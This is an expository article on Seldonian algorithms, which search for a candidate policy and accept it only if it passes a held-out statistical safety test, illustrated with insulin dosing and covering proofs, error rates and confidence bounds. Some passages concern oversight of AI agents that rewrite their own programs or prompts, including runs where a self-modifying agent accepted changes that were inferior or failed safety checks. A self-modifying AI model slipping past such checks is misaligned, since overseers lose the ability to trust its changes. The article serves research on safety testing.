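# Generating candidate policies and filtering them with a held-out safety test

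## What the two-stage pattern is and where it came from

Some learning systems use two stages to select a new policy, or rule for choosing actions. They first search past records for a promising policy, then run a statistical test on it using records that the search did not use. They adopt the policy only if it passes. Researchers have applied this pattern to insulin dosing, online advertising, predicting student grades and, more recently, language models.

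In insulin dosing the harm is easy to state. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal to counter the rise in blood sugar that the meal will cause. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term. Too much brings on hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and even death. Many patients rely on a small formula, a bolus calculator, to choose the dose. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on this case with a simulated patient, uses the following version:

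injection = (carbohydrate in the meal ÷ CR) + (current blood glucose − target) ÷ CF

A physician has to tune two numbers, CR and CF, for each patient. With CR at 10 and CF at 20, the dose for a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate and a reading 50 points above target is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 units. Lowering CR to 6 raises the dose to 12.5 units.

Suppose a program reads several hundred days of one patient's records and proposes new values of CR and CF that look better on those records. How could the physician know, before the patient uses the new values, that they will not cause more hypoglycemia than the current ones?

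The records used to choose the new values can't show whether those values are as good as they look. The program compared many pairs of values and kept the pair that did best on those days, so some of its apparent merit is probably luck. Trying the values on the patient would settle the question but put the patient at risk. The physician can instead withhold some of the records from the program and test its proposal on them.

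### The terms

A *policy* is a rule, often a trained model, that chooses an action or output for each situation. The bolus calculator with a particular CR and CF is a policy. The calculator the patient uses today is the *baseline policy*, and a new one that the search generates is a *candidate*.

The *safety constraint* is a measurable requirement, written g(policy) ≤ 0, where g is the expected harm minus the amount the user will tolerate. For the calculator, harm could be the share of days with hypoglycemia, and the tolerated amount could be the share under the baseline. Suppose hypoglycemia occurs on 10% of days under the current settings. New settings that would lower this to 8% are safe because g is −0.02, but settings that would raise it to 13% are not, because g is +0.03. "Safe" here means only that the policy meets this requirement. To set up the constraint, the user only has to recognise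 a bad day. In UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview from the university where much of this work began, a medical researcher marks which past blood-sugar traces contain hypoglycemia, without needing a theory of what caused it.

Nobody ever observes g itself, since it is an average over days that have not happened. Certainty is therefore out of reach, and a procedure that insisted on it would never change anything. The user instead picks an *error level* δ, commonly 0.05, which is the largest allowed probability that the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), write the requirement as

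Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a is the procedure and a(D) is the policy that comes out.

The probability in that formula refers to variation in the data. A given pair of CR and CF values either raises the rate of hypoglycemia or does not, but another few hundred days would have held different meals and readings, and the procedure might then have returned a different policy. Thomas and colleagues explain that if one could gather many complete data sets and run the procedure on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs should end in an unsafe policy. So δ is not the chance that a policy is unsafe once it has been accepted. If a search produced only unsafe candidates, every accepted policy would be unsafe, however rare acceptances were.

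A *confidence bound* is a number computed from a sample that lies on the safe side of the true value, which for harm means above it, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose each of 400 hidden days yields one noisy estimate of g, and the estimates average −0.03, or three fewer bad days in every hundred, with a standard deviation of 0.4. At δ = 0.05, a standard calculation with Student's t-distribution adds a margin of about 0.033, so the upper bound is +0.003. The candidate fails because the records are still compatible with a slight increase in harm. If the same average and standard deviation had come from 900 days, the margin would have been about 0.022 and the bound −0.008, so the candidate would have passed.

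A *false acceptance* occurs when a candidate has g above zero but its bound comes out at zero or below, because it happened to look safer on the hidden days than it is. The error level limits the probability of this mistake but not of the opposite one, rejecting a safe candidate, which may well be what happened with the 400 days. The probability that a safe candidate passes is the *power* of the test, and the designer has to work on it separately.

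### The procedure in four steps

1. Split the records into two parts. The *candidate data* are for the search, and the *held-out safety data* are for the test.
2. Search the candidate data for a policy that performs well, and settle on one candidate.
3. Compute the upper confidence bound on g for that candidate from the safety data, once.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return *No Solution Found*, and leave a *fallback policy*, usually the baseline, in use.

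UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the guarantee holds however the search in step 2 finds a candidate, as long as the search doesn't use the safety data. A neural network could produce the candidate, or a physician could write it by hand. Searching for candidates that are likely to pass makes the procedure return something useful more often, but doesn't change the error level. *Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 paper on a related method, says that a Seldonian algorithm (the name for methods that meet the requirement above) cannot regulate a policy that a third party has already trained. That seems right if "regulate" means "adjust", because the safety test can accept or refuse such a policy but cannot make it safer.

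Step 3 runs the test only once because repeated tests on the same safety data can raise the chance of returning an unsafe policy. If two candidates are tested on the same data and the procedure returns whichever passes, each may wrongly pass with probability up to δ, so the procedure's overall error probability can reach 2δ. Adjusting a candidate after it fails and retesting it on the same records has much the same effect, though it is harder to notice.

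Step 3 also poses a practical difficulty because the safety data come from days on which the patient used settings other than the candidate's. The test therefore has to estimate how the new policy would have done from what happened under the old one, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. A common technique gives more weight to recorded days whose settings the candidate would have been more likely to choose, and it needs some variety in the recorded settings. In the tutorial, the simulated patient's CR varies from day to day between 5 and 15 and the CF between 15 and 25, and the search is for a better, narrower range within those limits.

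Step 4 can return No Solution Found even when the test has not shown harm. The user may have asked for a very small δ and supplied few records, or there may be no policy that can meet the constraint, for instance when the user demands several conflicting definitions of fairness.

### Origins

The practice of evaluating a model on data that were not used to build it comes from statistics. *Held-out evaluation and cross-validation*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, defines held-out evaluation as splitting data into training data, used to estimate the model, and test data, used to evaluate it. Cross-validation repeats the split several times, with different records serving as test data each time. *Cross validation*, an annotated reading list, says that many people wrongly credit computer scientists with inventing the method, and cites papers by the statisticians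 M. Stone (1974) and Seymour Geisser and William F. Eddy (1979). Stone's paper is titled "Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions". The two-stage pattern keeps choice and assessment separate, so records held out for the safety test are never used in the search for a candidate policy.

Machine learning adopted the split and built its competitions on it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the practice: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." The two-stage pattern keeps the same freedom in training but replaces the ranking with a safety test, which checks one candidate against a fixed requirement and may reject it. Ranking is not enough because the best of ten dosing rules can still be worse for the patient than the rule already in use.

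The procedure took roughly its present form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) objected that most such algorithms came with no assurance that they would work, which ruled them out wherever a bad policy could be costly or dangerous. An earlier method, conservative policy iteration, improved steadily in theory, but they found that it needed an impractical amount of data to do so safely. In their own algorithm, the user chooses a performance floor and an error level, δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most δ. The algorithm already selects a candidate policy, tests it once for safety on data set aside for that test, and returns No Solution Found if the candidate fails. They used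 one fifth of the records to search for the candidate and kept four fifths for the test. They tried the algorithm on two standard toy problems and on targeting advertisements.

That version counted only poor performance as harm. This is too narrow for the insulin case, where new settings might bring average blood sugar closer to target but cause more hypoglycemia. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint of the paper that *Science* published in 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues let the user define g freely and impose several constraints, each with its own error level. They also extended the idea from reinforcement learning to predicting quantities, and by 2019 to classification. They called the framework Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. In Asimov's stories, fixed laws of robotics fail to control the machines,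 and Thomas and colleagues attributed this to the laws not allowing for probability.

Their main argument for the framework was that the designer of a learning algorithm should build in the safety assurance, because a physician who applies the algorithm is seldom a statistician. The physician would then need to specify only what counts as harm and how much risk of error to accept. They acknowledged that the framework does nothing about harms the user never thought to specify.

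A *Seldonian algorithm* is any learning algorithm that meets the probability requirement. The four steps are one way to build one, and UMass Amherst calls it a common misconception that they are the only way. Thomas and his co-authors call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* when its confidence bound relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that the average of a limited sample is exactly normally distributed. Its error level then holds only approximately. An algorithm that uses the t-distribution calculation in the example above is quasi-Seldonian.

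Later work has applied the same structure to new problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses candidate selection and a safety test to train language models. It assumes that users' prompts after release resemble those in the data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) deals with clinical decisions and tests a whole family of policies at once, correcting for the number of policies. It fixes the family before anyone looks at the safety outcomes.

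### Why a safety penalty does not do the same job

A more familiar way to discourage harm is to have the program maximise performance minus λ times harm, where λ is a weight that somebody has to choose. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial's main reward for insulin dosing is similar, since it penalises low blood sugar more than high. But the tutorial warns that a policy chosen this way may still cause hypoglycemia, and that one would not know how likely this is.

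Part of the trouble is choosing the weight λ. If λ is too small, harm doesn't affect which policy the search picks, and if it is too large, only harm does. The right value depends on how performance and harm trade off in this patient, which nobody knows beforehand. A limit on harm is much easier to set because it is in units a physician understands, such as bad days per hundred.

Even a well-chosen weight would not certify that a policy is safe, because the search computes the penalty from the same records it uses to optimise the policy. Thomas and colleagues point out that, whatever the value of λ, the search can therefore settle on a policy that shows no harm in those records but does a good deal of harm on new data. Raising λ pushes the search further towards policies that look harmless on these records, but when there are few records, many harmful policies will look harmless too.

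In a study of diabetes treatment, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) report that policies which satisfied their safety constraints during training often broke them on patients who were not in the training data. This shows that compliance in training is weak evidence of safety. But the new patients also differed from the old ones, so a safety test on held-out records of the old patients could also have missed these violations.

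A penalty is still useful, but it belongs in step 2, where it can steer the search towards candidates that will pass. The designer can guess λ there if necessary, since a bad guess will reduce power somewhat but won't change the bound on false acceptances.

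## Why a separate test keeps the guarantee

### What goes wrong without the split

A physician who doesn't divide the records has to use all of them both to compare policies and to test them. With just two new pairs of insulin settings, this can double the error rate to 2δ. The increase depends on how often both pairs pass on the same records. Suppose that both are unsafe and that each has a 5% chance of passing. The error rate is 5% if they always pass on the same records, 9.75% if their results are independent, and 10% if they never pass on the same records.

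A real search compares far more than two policies. With 20 unsafe candidates and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Tests on shared records are seldom independent, since two nearly identical policies will mostly pass or fail together. The true chance is therefore often lower, though it can be higher.

If an algorithm keeps every policy that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ and returns the best of them, the probability of returning an unsafe policy can be as large as δ times the number of policies, up to a maximum of 1, as Thomas and colleagues point out in the supplement to their 2019 paper. At δ = 0.05, twenty policies are enough to reach that maximum. Varying CR and CF in steps of 0.1 over the ranges in the insulin tutorial gives more than 10,000 pairs.

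For any one policy chosen before looking at the records, a 95% confidence bound will hold in at least 95 of every 100 possible sets of records. That doesn't mean the bounds for all policies will hold at once in 95 of 100 sets. With thousands of policies, most sets of records will give a few of them bounds that are too favorable, and the search tends to pick one of those.

### The proof

Call the candidate data C and the safety data S. Let θ be a policy and U(θ, S) the upper confidence bound on its g. The proof uses one property of the bound, which holds for any θ chosen without looking at S:

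Pr( U(θ, S) < g(θ) ) ≤ δ

The procedure can return an unsafe policy only by returning the candidate, since the fallback counts as safe. When that happens, the bound is at or below zero but the candidate's true g is above zero, so the bound is below the true value. Limiting how often the bound is wrong about the candidate therefore limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe policy.

Now hold the candidate data fixed at some particular set of records, c. The search has only c to work with, so it ends at one definite policy, θ(c). (If the search uses random numbers, they count as part of c.) The safety data are independent of the candidate data, so fixing c leaves the chances of every possible S as they were. As far as S is concerned, θ(c) is just a policy that somebody named beforehand, and the property above applies:

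Pr( error | C = c ) ≤ δ

Different candidate data might have led to a different candidate, perhaps a much worse one, but the same limit holds for each. The overall error rate is the average of these conditional rates, weighted by how likely each c is:

Pr( error ) = Σ Pr( C = c ) · Pr( error | C = c ) ≤ Σ Pr( C = c ) · δ = δ

The last equality holds because the weights sum to 1. An average of numbers that are all at most 0.05 can't be more than 0.05.

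The argument would fail if the search had also used the safety data S. Fixing everything the search saw, which is how the argument fixes c, would then fix S as well. The bound would be either right or wrong for that candidate and those records, with no randomness left for the 5% to describe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* writes out this proof for language models. It starts with the same step, that if the output is unsafe, the bound must be below the true value. It then shows that the held-out estimates of harm are independent and correct on average, so the t-distribution bound applies. Near the end, it also states that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Read literally, this doesn't follow, because a search might produce only unsafe candidates. The theorem concerns what the procedure returns, so it doesn't need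 this claim.

### What the search is free to do

The proof holds whether the search compared ten policies or ten million, and it doesn't depend on how the search works. The guarantee would hold even if a bug reversed the sign of harm and made the generator look for the most dangerous settings. Every candidate would then be unsafe, but at most 5% of runs would return one, and the rest would end in No Solution Found.

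A bad search therefore reduces power. Thomas and colleagues saw this in 2015 with their simplest search, which did nothing to prevent overfitting (fitting chance patterns in a small sample). With few records, it tended to find a policy that looked exceptional and seemed sure to pass the safety test, but then failed it. Without the held-out data, the algorithm would have returned that policy.

This freedom is qualified when the test is only approximately valid. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proves, for a split-sample test of whether a new algorithm is fairer or more accurate than an old one, that the error level holds in large samples whatever rule selected the candidate. But the proof requires the approximation to behave well across the whole class of algorithms the rule can choose from. Without this condition, a search might favour policies for which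 the approximation is poor, such as dosing rules whose harm is very rare and very large. The condition is unnecessary for a bound that is valid for every policy at every sample size, such as one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that harm has a known range.

In the language-model study, 30 trials at δ = 0.1 returned no unsafe models. This is weak evidence for the test, because every candidate passed it, so the result mostly reflects a good search. Even a procedure with a true failure rate of 9% would get through 30 trials without a failure about 6% of the time. The 2019 experiments by Thomas and colleagues are more informative. They trained programs to predict whether Brazilian students' grades would exceed a threshold, under five definitions of fairness, and repeated this 250 times. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing algorithms that aim for fairness but lack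 the guarantee a held-out test provides, each gave unfair results under at least one definition. Only the algorithms with the held-out test reliably met all five, and they often returned No Solution Found when data were scarce.

### When the fallback is not safe

The first step of the proof assumed that No Solution Found can't be an error. Thomas and colleagues add No Solution Found to the possible outputs and define its g to be zero or below, which makes the assumption true by definition. Whether it holds in practice depends on the policy that stays in use.

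The fallback automatically meets the constraint when the constraint compares the candidate with the baseline and the baseline is the fallback. If the requirement is "no more hypoglycemia than under the current settings", the current settings meet it, however bad they are. But the fallback can fail an absolute requirement. Suppose the physician will tolerate hypoglycemia on at most 8% of days and the current settings cause it on 10%. Each time the procedure returns No Solution Found, the patient stays on a policy with g = +0.02. If that happens in 70% of runs, the patient ends up with an unsafe policy in at least 70% of runs, even though the test worked as designed.

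*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) isolates this effect in agents that rewrite their own programs. The experiment started from a program that had already failed its safety checks and offered two replacements written by a language model. It compared two rules for what to run if both replacements failed, using the same proposals and test results for each. One rule kept the current, unsafe program, and the other restored the original program, which was correct and safe. In a further analysis of 432 sets of candidates, once the checks covered everything, the only remaining safety gap came from sets in which no candidate passed.

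If the fallback is safe, a procedure that always returns No Solution Found meets any error level, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. That procedure is useless, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that a procedure is useful.

### What δ does not mean

Someone with an accepted policy will probably want to know what fraction of accepted policies are unsafe. The error level δ doesn't limit that fraction, which can be far larger.

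Suppose the procedure runs 1,000 times, each time on new data, and a poor search produces 900 unsafe candidates and 100 safe ones. If 5% of the unsafe candidates and 60% of the safe ones pass the test, the procedure returns 45 unsafe policies and 60 safe ones. About 43% of the 105 returned policies are unsafe, but only 4.5% of the 1,000 runs returned an unsafe policy, which is within the 5% limit.

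The general formula is Bayes' rule. If u is the share of candidates that are unsafe, f the rate at which unsafe candidates pass and w the power, then

unsafe share among those that pass = u·f ÷ ( u·f + (1 − u)·w )

It may be easier to think in odds. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which models decisions to release AI models, describes a pool of candidates by its imbalance, the number of unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. Here the imbalance is 9. Multiplying by 0.05 and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.75, so three unsafe policies pass for every four safe ones.

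The quality of the search has a large effect on this share, even though the proof doesn't depend on it. With the same pass rates, the unsafe share among candidates that pass would be about 8% if half of all candidates were unsafe, and about 89% if 99% were. Raising the power from 60% to 90% in the original example helps less, reducing the share from 43% to 33%.

The example is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes every unsafe candidate passes 5% of the time, when only candidates on the very edge of the constraint pass that often. In the test with 400 safety days and a standard deviation of 0.4, a candidate passes if its average estimate of g is about −0.033 or lower. A candidate that truly adds one bad day per hundred would pass in roughly 1.6% of runs, and one that adds three would pass in less than 0.1%. So the unsafe policies that pass will tend to be only slightly unsafe, unless the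 search produces a great many very unsafe ones.

To guarantee the share directly, one would have to know u, which depends on the search, the patient and the luck of the candidate data. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which applies the same formula to conclusions that a checker accepts, says that one has to measure the base rate and the conditional error rates on the population in question, including its hard cases. Nobody has those measurements for a new dosing algorithm. The main argument for using the limit δ is that it is available without them, but one can only state it before the run. In *Certified Safety Curation*, which covers a method that certifies training data, Haroon and Fleming (2026) bound the joint probability of a certificate and a violation, and they warn that the probability of a violation given a certificate can exceed δ where certificates are rare.

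A rule with certified limits on its error rates can still be wrong in almost half of its confirmations. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies software that watches video of gallbladder operations and confirms that the surgeon has a sufficient view of the anatomy before cutting. Only 21% of the test videos showed a sufficient view. With one of the study's two scoring models, the certified rule gave 5.0 confirmations per 100 videos, of which 2.3 were false, while the standard rule gave 18.0, of which 8.3 were false. Certification cut the number of false confirmations by almost three quarters, but about 46% of confirmations were false under both rules. No threshold could be certified to limit that share even to 30%.

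When a system makes a long series of decisions, one can try to limit the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) study agents that repeatedly propose changes to their own prompts and tools. They define a *false evolution rate*, the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss of performance, counted as zero if the agent accepts none. In their experiments, when a rule accepted any change with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were inferior. The average was 2.78% with their own method, which requires stronger evidence and corrects for reused data. For a single candidate, the false evolution rate is the same as the probability of a false acceptance, which δ already limits, because the proportion is 1 if an unsafe candidate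 passes and 0 otherwise.

### What the proof assumes

Apart from a safe fallback, the guarantee rests on four assumptions.

1. The safety data are independent of everything that shaped the candidate. This rules out more than feeding the wrong file to the search. A physician who studies charts of all the records before deciding which settings to search has already let the safety data influence the candidate. Related records cause the same trouble. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, split advertising data into training, validation and test files so that each user appeared in only one of them, since several visits by one person are not independent. For a single patient, an illness that lasts a week could likewise affect both parts if the physician assigned days at random. The usual bounds also need the safety records to be independent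 of one another.

2. The procedure uses the safety data for one test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts who keep choosing new hypotheses in the light of earlier results on a held-out set can easily overfit to that set. Corrections exist for testing several candidates, but they have to be part of the design. Even with new safety data each time, δ applies to each run separately. Over 20 independent runs with unsafe candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is again up to 64%.

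3. The bound is valid for the policy under test. The estimates of harm must be correct on average, which is harder to arrange when the records come from a different policy. If a candidate would give doses that the recorded policy never gave, reweighting the records can't recover what those doses would do. Thomas and colleagues note that their estimate of performance then comes out too low, which errs on the side of caution. An estimate of how often harm occurs would also come out too low, and there the error makes the candidate look safer than it is.

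4. The conditions in which the policy will operate resemble those that produced the data. In the proof, g is an average over the same distribution as the safety records. If the patient takes up running or changes diet, the bound still describes the old life. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because behaviour drifts. Care in splitting and testing can secure the other three assumptions, at least in principle, but no test on past records can secure this one.

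## Designing the safety test

The proof assumes that the harm measure, error level and confidence bound have already been chosen. In practice, the test's designers have to choose them, along with the records used in the test, before anyone looks at the safety data. It helps to choose the bound last, because the right one depends on the harm measure and the number of independent records.

### What counts as harm

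The test needs one number from each record, and those numbers must average to g. UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes a simple way to get them. The user labels each outcome 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The number for each record is the label under the new policy minus the label under the current one. For a fixed limit, such as 8% of days, the user subtracts 0.08 from the new policy's label instead.

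A yes/no label counts a slightly low reading the same as a coma. The physician could instead score severity from 0 to 1, or set two constraints, one on all hypoglycemia and a stricter one on episodes that need emergency help. With two constraints on one candidate, the probability of accepting an unsafe candidate is still at most δ, because an unsafe candidate breaks at least one constraint and would have to pass the test for that constraint by luck. Testing two candidates would double that limit. The tutorial code in UMass' *Safety Test* checks the constraints in turn and rejects the candidate at the first failure.

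Some requirements can't be written as an average of per-record numbers. Suppose a program predicts students' grades, and the user wants its mean squared errors for men and for women to differ by at most 1. This requirement limits the absolute value of a difference, which isn't an average of per-record numbers. Stephen Giguere's solution, which UMass explains, is to compute a confidence interval for each group's error and use the two intervals to bound g. If the interval is 2.0 to 2.6 for men and 1.5 to 2.1 for women, the difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1. Its absolute value is then at most 1.1, and g is at most 0.1. The candidate fails because this upper bound is above 0. Both intervals have to hold at once, so the test must split δ between them.

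A measure can also miss the real harm altogether, and no bound will reveal that.

### The threshold and δ

The threshold largely determines how much data the test needs, because halving the gap between the true harm and the limit roughly quadruples the number of safety days required. Suppose the daily estimates of g have a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, and δ is 0.05. A candidate that truly removes three bad days in every hundred needs about 1,100 safety days for an 80% chance of passing the t-distribution test. One that removes two needs about 2,500, and one that removes only one needs about 9,900.

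Lowering δ requires comparatively little extra data. For the candidate that removes three bad days, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 1,100 days to about 1,800, and lowering it to 0.001 raises the requirement to about 2,700. Where a false acceptance could kill someone, there is therefore little statistical reason to stay at 0.05. However, a very small δ requires a bound that is accurate far out in the tail, where approximate bounds tend to be worst.

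### The independent unit

The n in every formula below is the number of independent records, which may be far fewer than the rows in the file. The unit that counts as one record has to match the claim being tested. If the claim is about one patient's future days, the unit is a day, or perhaps a week if illness makes neighbouring days alike. If the physician wants settings that suit patients in general, the unit is a patient, so 400 days from 20 patients count as only 20 observations. In a multi-step task such as a long course of treatment, the unit is the whole episode, because each step depends on the ones before it.

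If two days from the same patient have a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 days from those 20 patients, with 20 days each, carry about as much information as 138 independent days. A test that treats all 400 as independent will then pass a candidate exactly at the limit of the constraint about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

Claims about new environments need an even larger unit of observation, the whole environment. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms whose guarantees extend to environments that were not necessarily in the training set. A thousand episodes from each of three hospitals would show quite precisely how a policy performs in those three, but would count as only three observations for a claim about a fourth.

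### The split

The Seldonian tutorial uses 40% of the records for the search and 60% for the test, while Thomas and colleagues used 20% and 80% in 2015. UMass calls the tutorial's choice arbitrary and the best split an open question. A search with too few records finds a poor candidate, and a test with too few has a bound too loose for even a good candidate to pass. UMass suggests treating the split as a stopping problem, in which the search keeps drawing records from the pool until the next one would be more useful in the test.

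The margin shrinks slowly as safety records are added. With 1,000 records and a standard deviation of 0.4, 600 safety records give a margin of about 0.027 and 800 give about 0.023. The extra 200 records shrink the margin by 13% but halve the candidate data. That is probably worthwhile when the search only has to tune two numbers, like CR and CF, but not when it has to train a neural network. A sensible approach is to calculate how many safety records would give a candidate as good as the physician hopes to find a decent chance of passing, reserve that many, and use the rest for the search. The calculation also shows the physician, before running anything, whether the file has too few records.

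The order of the rows in the file matters too. The tutorial code doesn't shuffle them, so the first 40% go to the search. If the rows are in date order, the test uses the most recent records, which is usually sensible. If they are sorted by severity, the search and the test use records from different populations.

### How safety data leak into the search

Whether a dataset serves as a test set depends on how it is used, whatever it is called (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). Safety records can influence the candidate policy even if nobody opens the file that holds them.

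Duplicated records can easily leak safety data into the search. If an export error copies some days, a random split will put copies of some of those days in both parts. Copies within the safety data also inflate n. If every day in the earlier 400-day example were duplicated, the file would have 800 rows, the bound would drop from +0.003 to −0.007, and the candidate would pass on the same evidence. The error rate for a borderline candidate would then be about 12%.

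When the same patients appear in both parts, the search can find settings that suit those particular people, and the test will confirm that fit without providing much evidence about new patients. After removing duplicates, the designer can keep all of each patient's records in one part, as Theocharous and colleagues did with advertising users.

The damage from setting a threshold after seeing results depends on the threshold. Suppose the bound on hypoglycemia comes out at 8.3% of days, and the physician raises the limit from 8% to 8.5%. The bound is still as reliable as before, because it doesn't depend on the limit. But the limit no longer protects the patient, since every candidate would pass under some limit. If the physician instead changes the blood-sugar reading that counts as hypoglycemia, trying four cut-offs until the candidate passes amounts to four tests, and the error rate can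 reach 20%. The same applies to a cut-off inside the policy, such as the risk score at which a program raises an alarm, because each new value makes a new candidate.

Test results can also leak into the search for later candidates. Thomas and colleagues designed a version of their algorithm that runs repeatedly, using each policy that passes to generate the next batch of records. In the variant they recommend, old safety records stay in later tests. But those records had already influenced the next candidate, because they helped decide which policy ran next and therefore which new records the search saw. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the bias to be small and the gain from a growing test set to be large. On the three problems they studied, the observed error rates were at most 0.6%, well below the allowed 5%. However, the proof covers this variant only until the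 first change of policy.

### Five bounds

All five bounds below assume independent records. In the table, k is the number of harmful outcomes, V is the sample variance and s is the sample standard deviation. The last column gives the number of trials needed to certify a harm rate below 1% at δ = 0.05 if none of the trials is harmful.

| Bound | Upper bound on average harm | Further assumption | Harmless trials for 1% |
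|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | the rate p at which k or fewer harms in n trials have probability δ | harm is yes or no | 299 |
| Hoeffding | average + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n ) | harm lies between 0 and 1 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | average + √( 2V ln(2/δ) ÷ n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) ÷ 3(n − 1) | harm lies between 0 and 1 | 862 |
| Student's t | average + t × s ÷ √n | the sample average is normally distributed | 2 |
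| Simple bootstrap | the 1 − δ quantile of averages over resampled data | the sample resembles the population | any number |

The Clopper–Pearson bound is computed directly from the binomial distribution. If none of n trials is harmful, the upper bound p on the rate of harm satisfies (1 − p)^n = δ. At δ = 0.05, certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 harmless trials, because 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. At this δ, n harmless trials certify a rate below about 3/n.

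These are minimum numbers, and a policy that meets the limit will often fail a test of exactly 299 trials. A policy with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 trials without harm only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. It is better to plan for more trials and allow some harmful outcomes. Certifying the 1% limit takes 473 trials with one harmful outcome and 628 with two. The designer has to fix the number of trials beforehand, since continuing until the policy passes would again be repeated testing.

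*Hoeffding's inequality* also covers scores between 0 and 1. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, its margin is √(2.996 ÷ 2,000), about 0.039, so an average harm of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.089. The margin is proportional to the range of the scores, so it doubles to 0.077 for the difference between two yes/no labels, which runs from −1 to 1.

Hoeffding's margin does not depend on how much the scores vary. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a version of the *empirical Bernstein* bound, which uses the sample variance. With 1,000 records and a variance of 0.01, its margin is about 0.017, less than half of Hoeffding's. The formula contains 2/δ because the variance is also estimated, which uses up some of the allowed error. When the scores vary a lot, the empirical Bernstein margin is larger than Hoeffding's. With 1,000 records, the two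 are equal at a standard deviation of roughly 0.35, and at the largest possible variance, about 0.25, the empirical Bernstein margin reaches 0.052. The designer has to pick one bound in advance or split δ between them, because computing both and using the smaller margin is another way of testing twice. Maurer and Pontil also show that the records need not all come from the same distribution, which helps when the unit is a patient and patients differ.

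The Seldonian tutorial uses *Student's t*, whose margin depends on the sample standard deviation and a multiplier of about 1.65 for large n. The *bootstrap* draws n records at random from the sample, with replacement, and averages them. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and calculates the bound from the spread of the averages. A refined version, BCa, corrects for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly use it to analyse their results. Both methods usually give tighter bounds than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein, but an algorithm that uses either is only quasi-Seldonian.

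In 2015, Thomas and colleagues compared three methods of computing a 95% lower bound on a mean. They ran 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and counted an error when the bound was above the true mean. A variant of empirical Bernstein that caps very large values made no errors, so it was much more cautious than it needed to be. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% at all sample sizes.

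That caution increases the amount of data needed to approve a new policy. On Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the capped bound never approved a new policy with 50 episodes, though it did with 900. BCa needed the least data of the three.

The t-test erred on the safe side in the simulation, but Thomas and colleagues were computing lower bounds on performance, and a safety test on harm needs an upper bound. When the long tail is on the high side, a small sample usually misses it, so both the average and the standard deviation come out too low. This makes a lower bound on performance too cautious and an upper bound on harm too low. For the same gamma distribution, a standard correction for skewness puts the error rate of the upper t-bound at roughly 8% with 20 records and 6% with 200.

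### Rare disasters

Errors can be far worse when harm is rare and severe. Suppose that each day a policy has a 0.001 probability of causing a disaster that scores 100, and otherwise does no harm. Its expected harm is 0.1 per day. If the user tolerates at most 0.05, the policy is unsafe, with g = +0.05.

A sample of 500 days contains no disaster with probability 0.999^500, or 61%. Every score in such a sample is zero, so the average and standard deviation are zero, and so is the t-bound on harm. Subtracting the tolerated 0.05 gives −0.05, and the policy passes. The true error rate is therefore 61%, not the stated 5%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 500 zeros gives only zeros.

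The bounds with guarantees reject the policy on the same data. With scores from 0 to 100, Hoeffding's bound after 500 harmless days is about 5.5 and the empirical Bernstein bound is about 1.7. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of disasters is 0.6%, which allows an expected harm of up to 0.6. All three are far above 0.05 because, unlike the t-test, they account for the possibility of a disaster that scores 100. If the harm has no known maximum, no bound can limit its average without some other assumption about the tail.

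For harms of this kind, the best choice is probably a separate constraint on the disaster rate, tested with Clopper–Pearson. The sample has to be large enough that it would likely include a disaster. In this example, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 2,995 days, the same number as before.

### Records from a different policy

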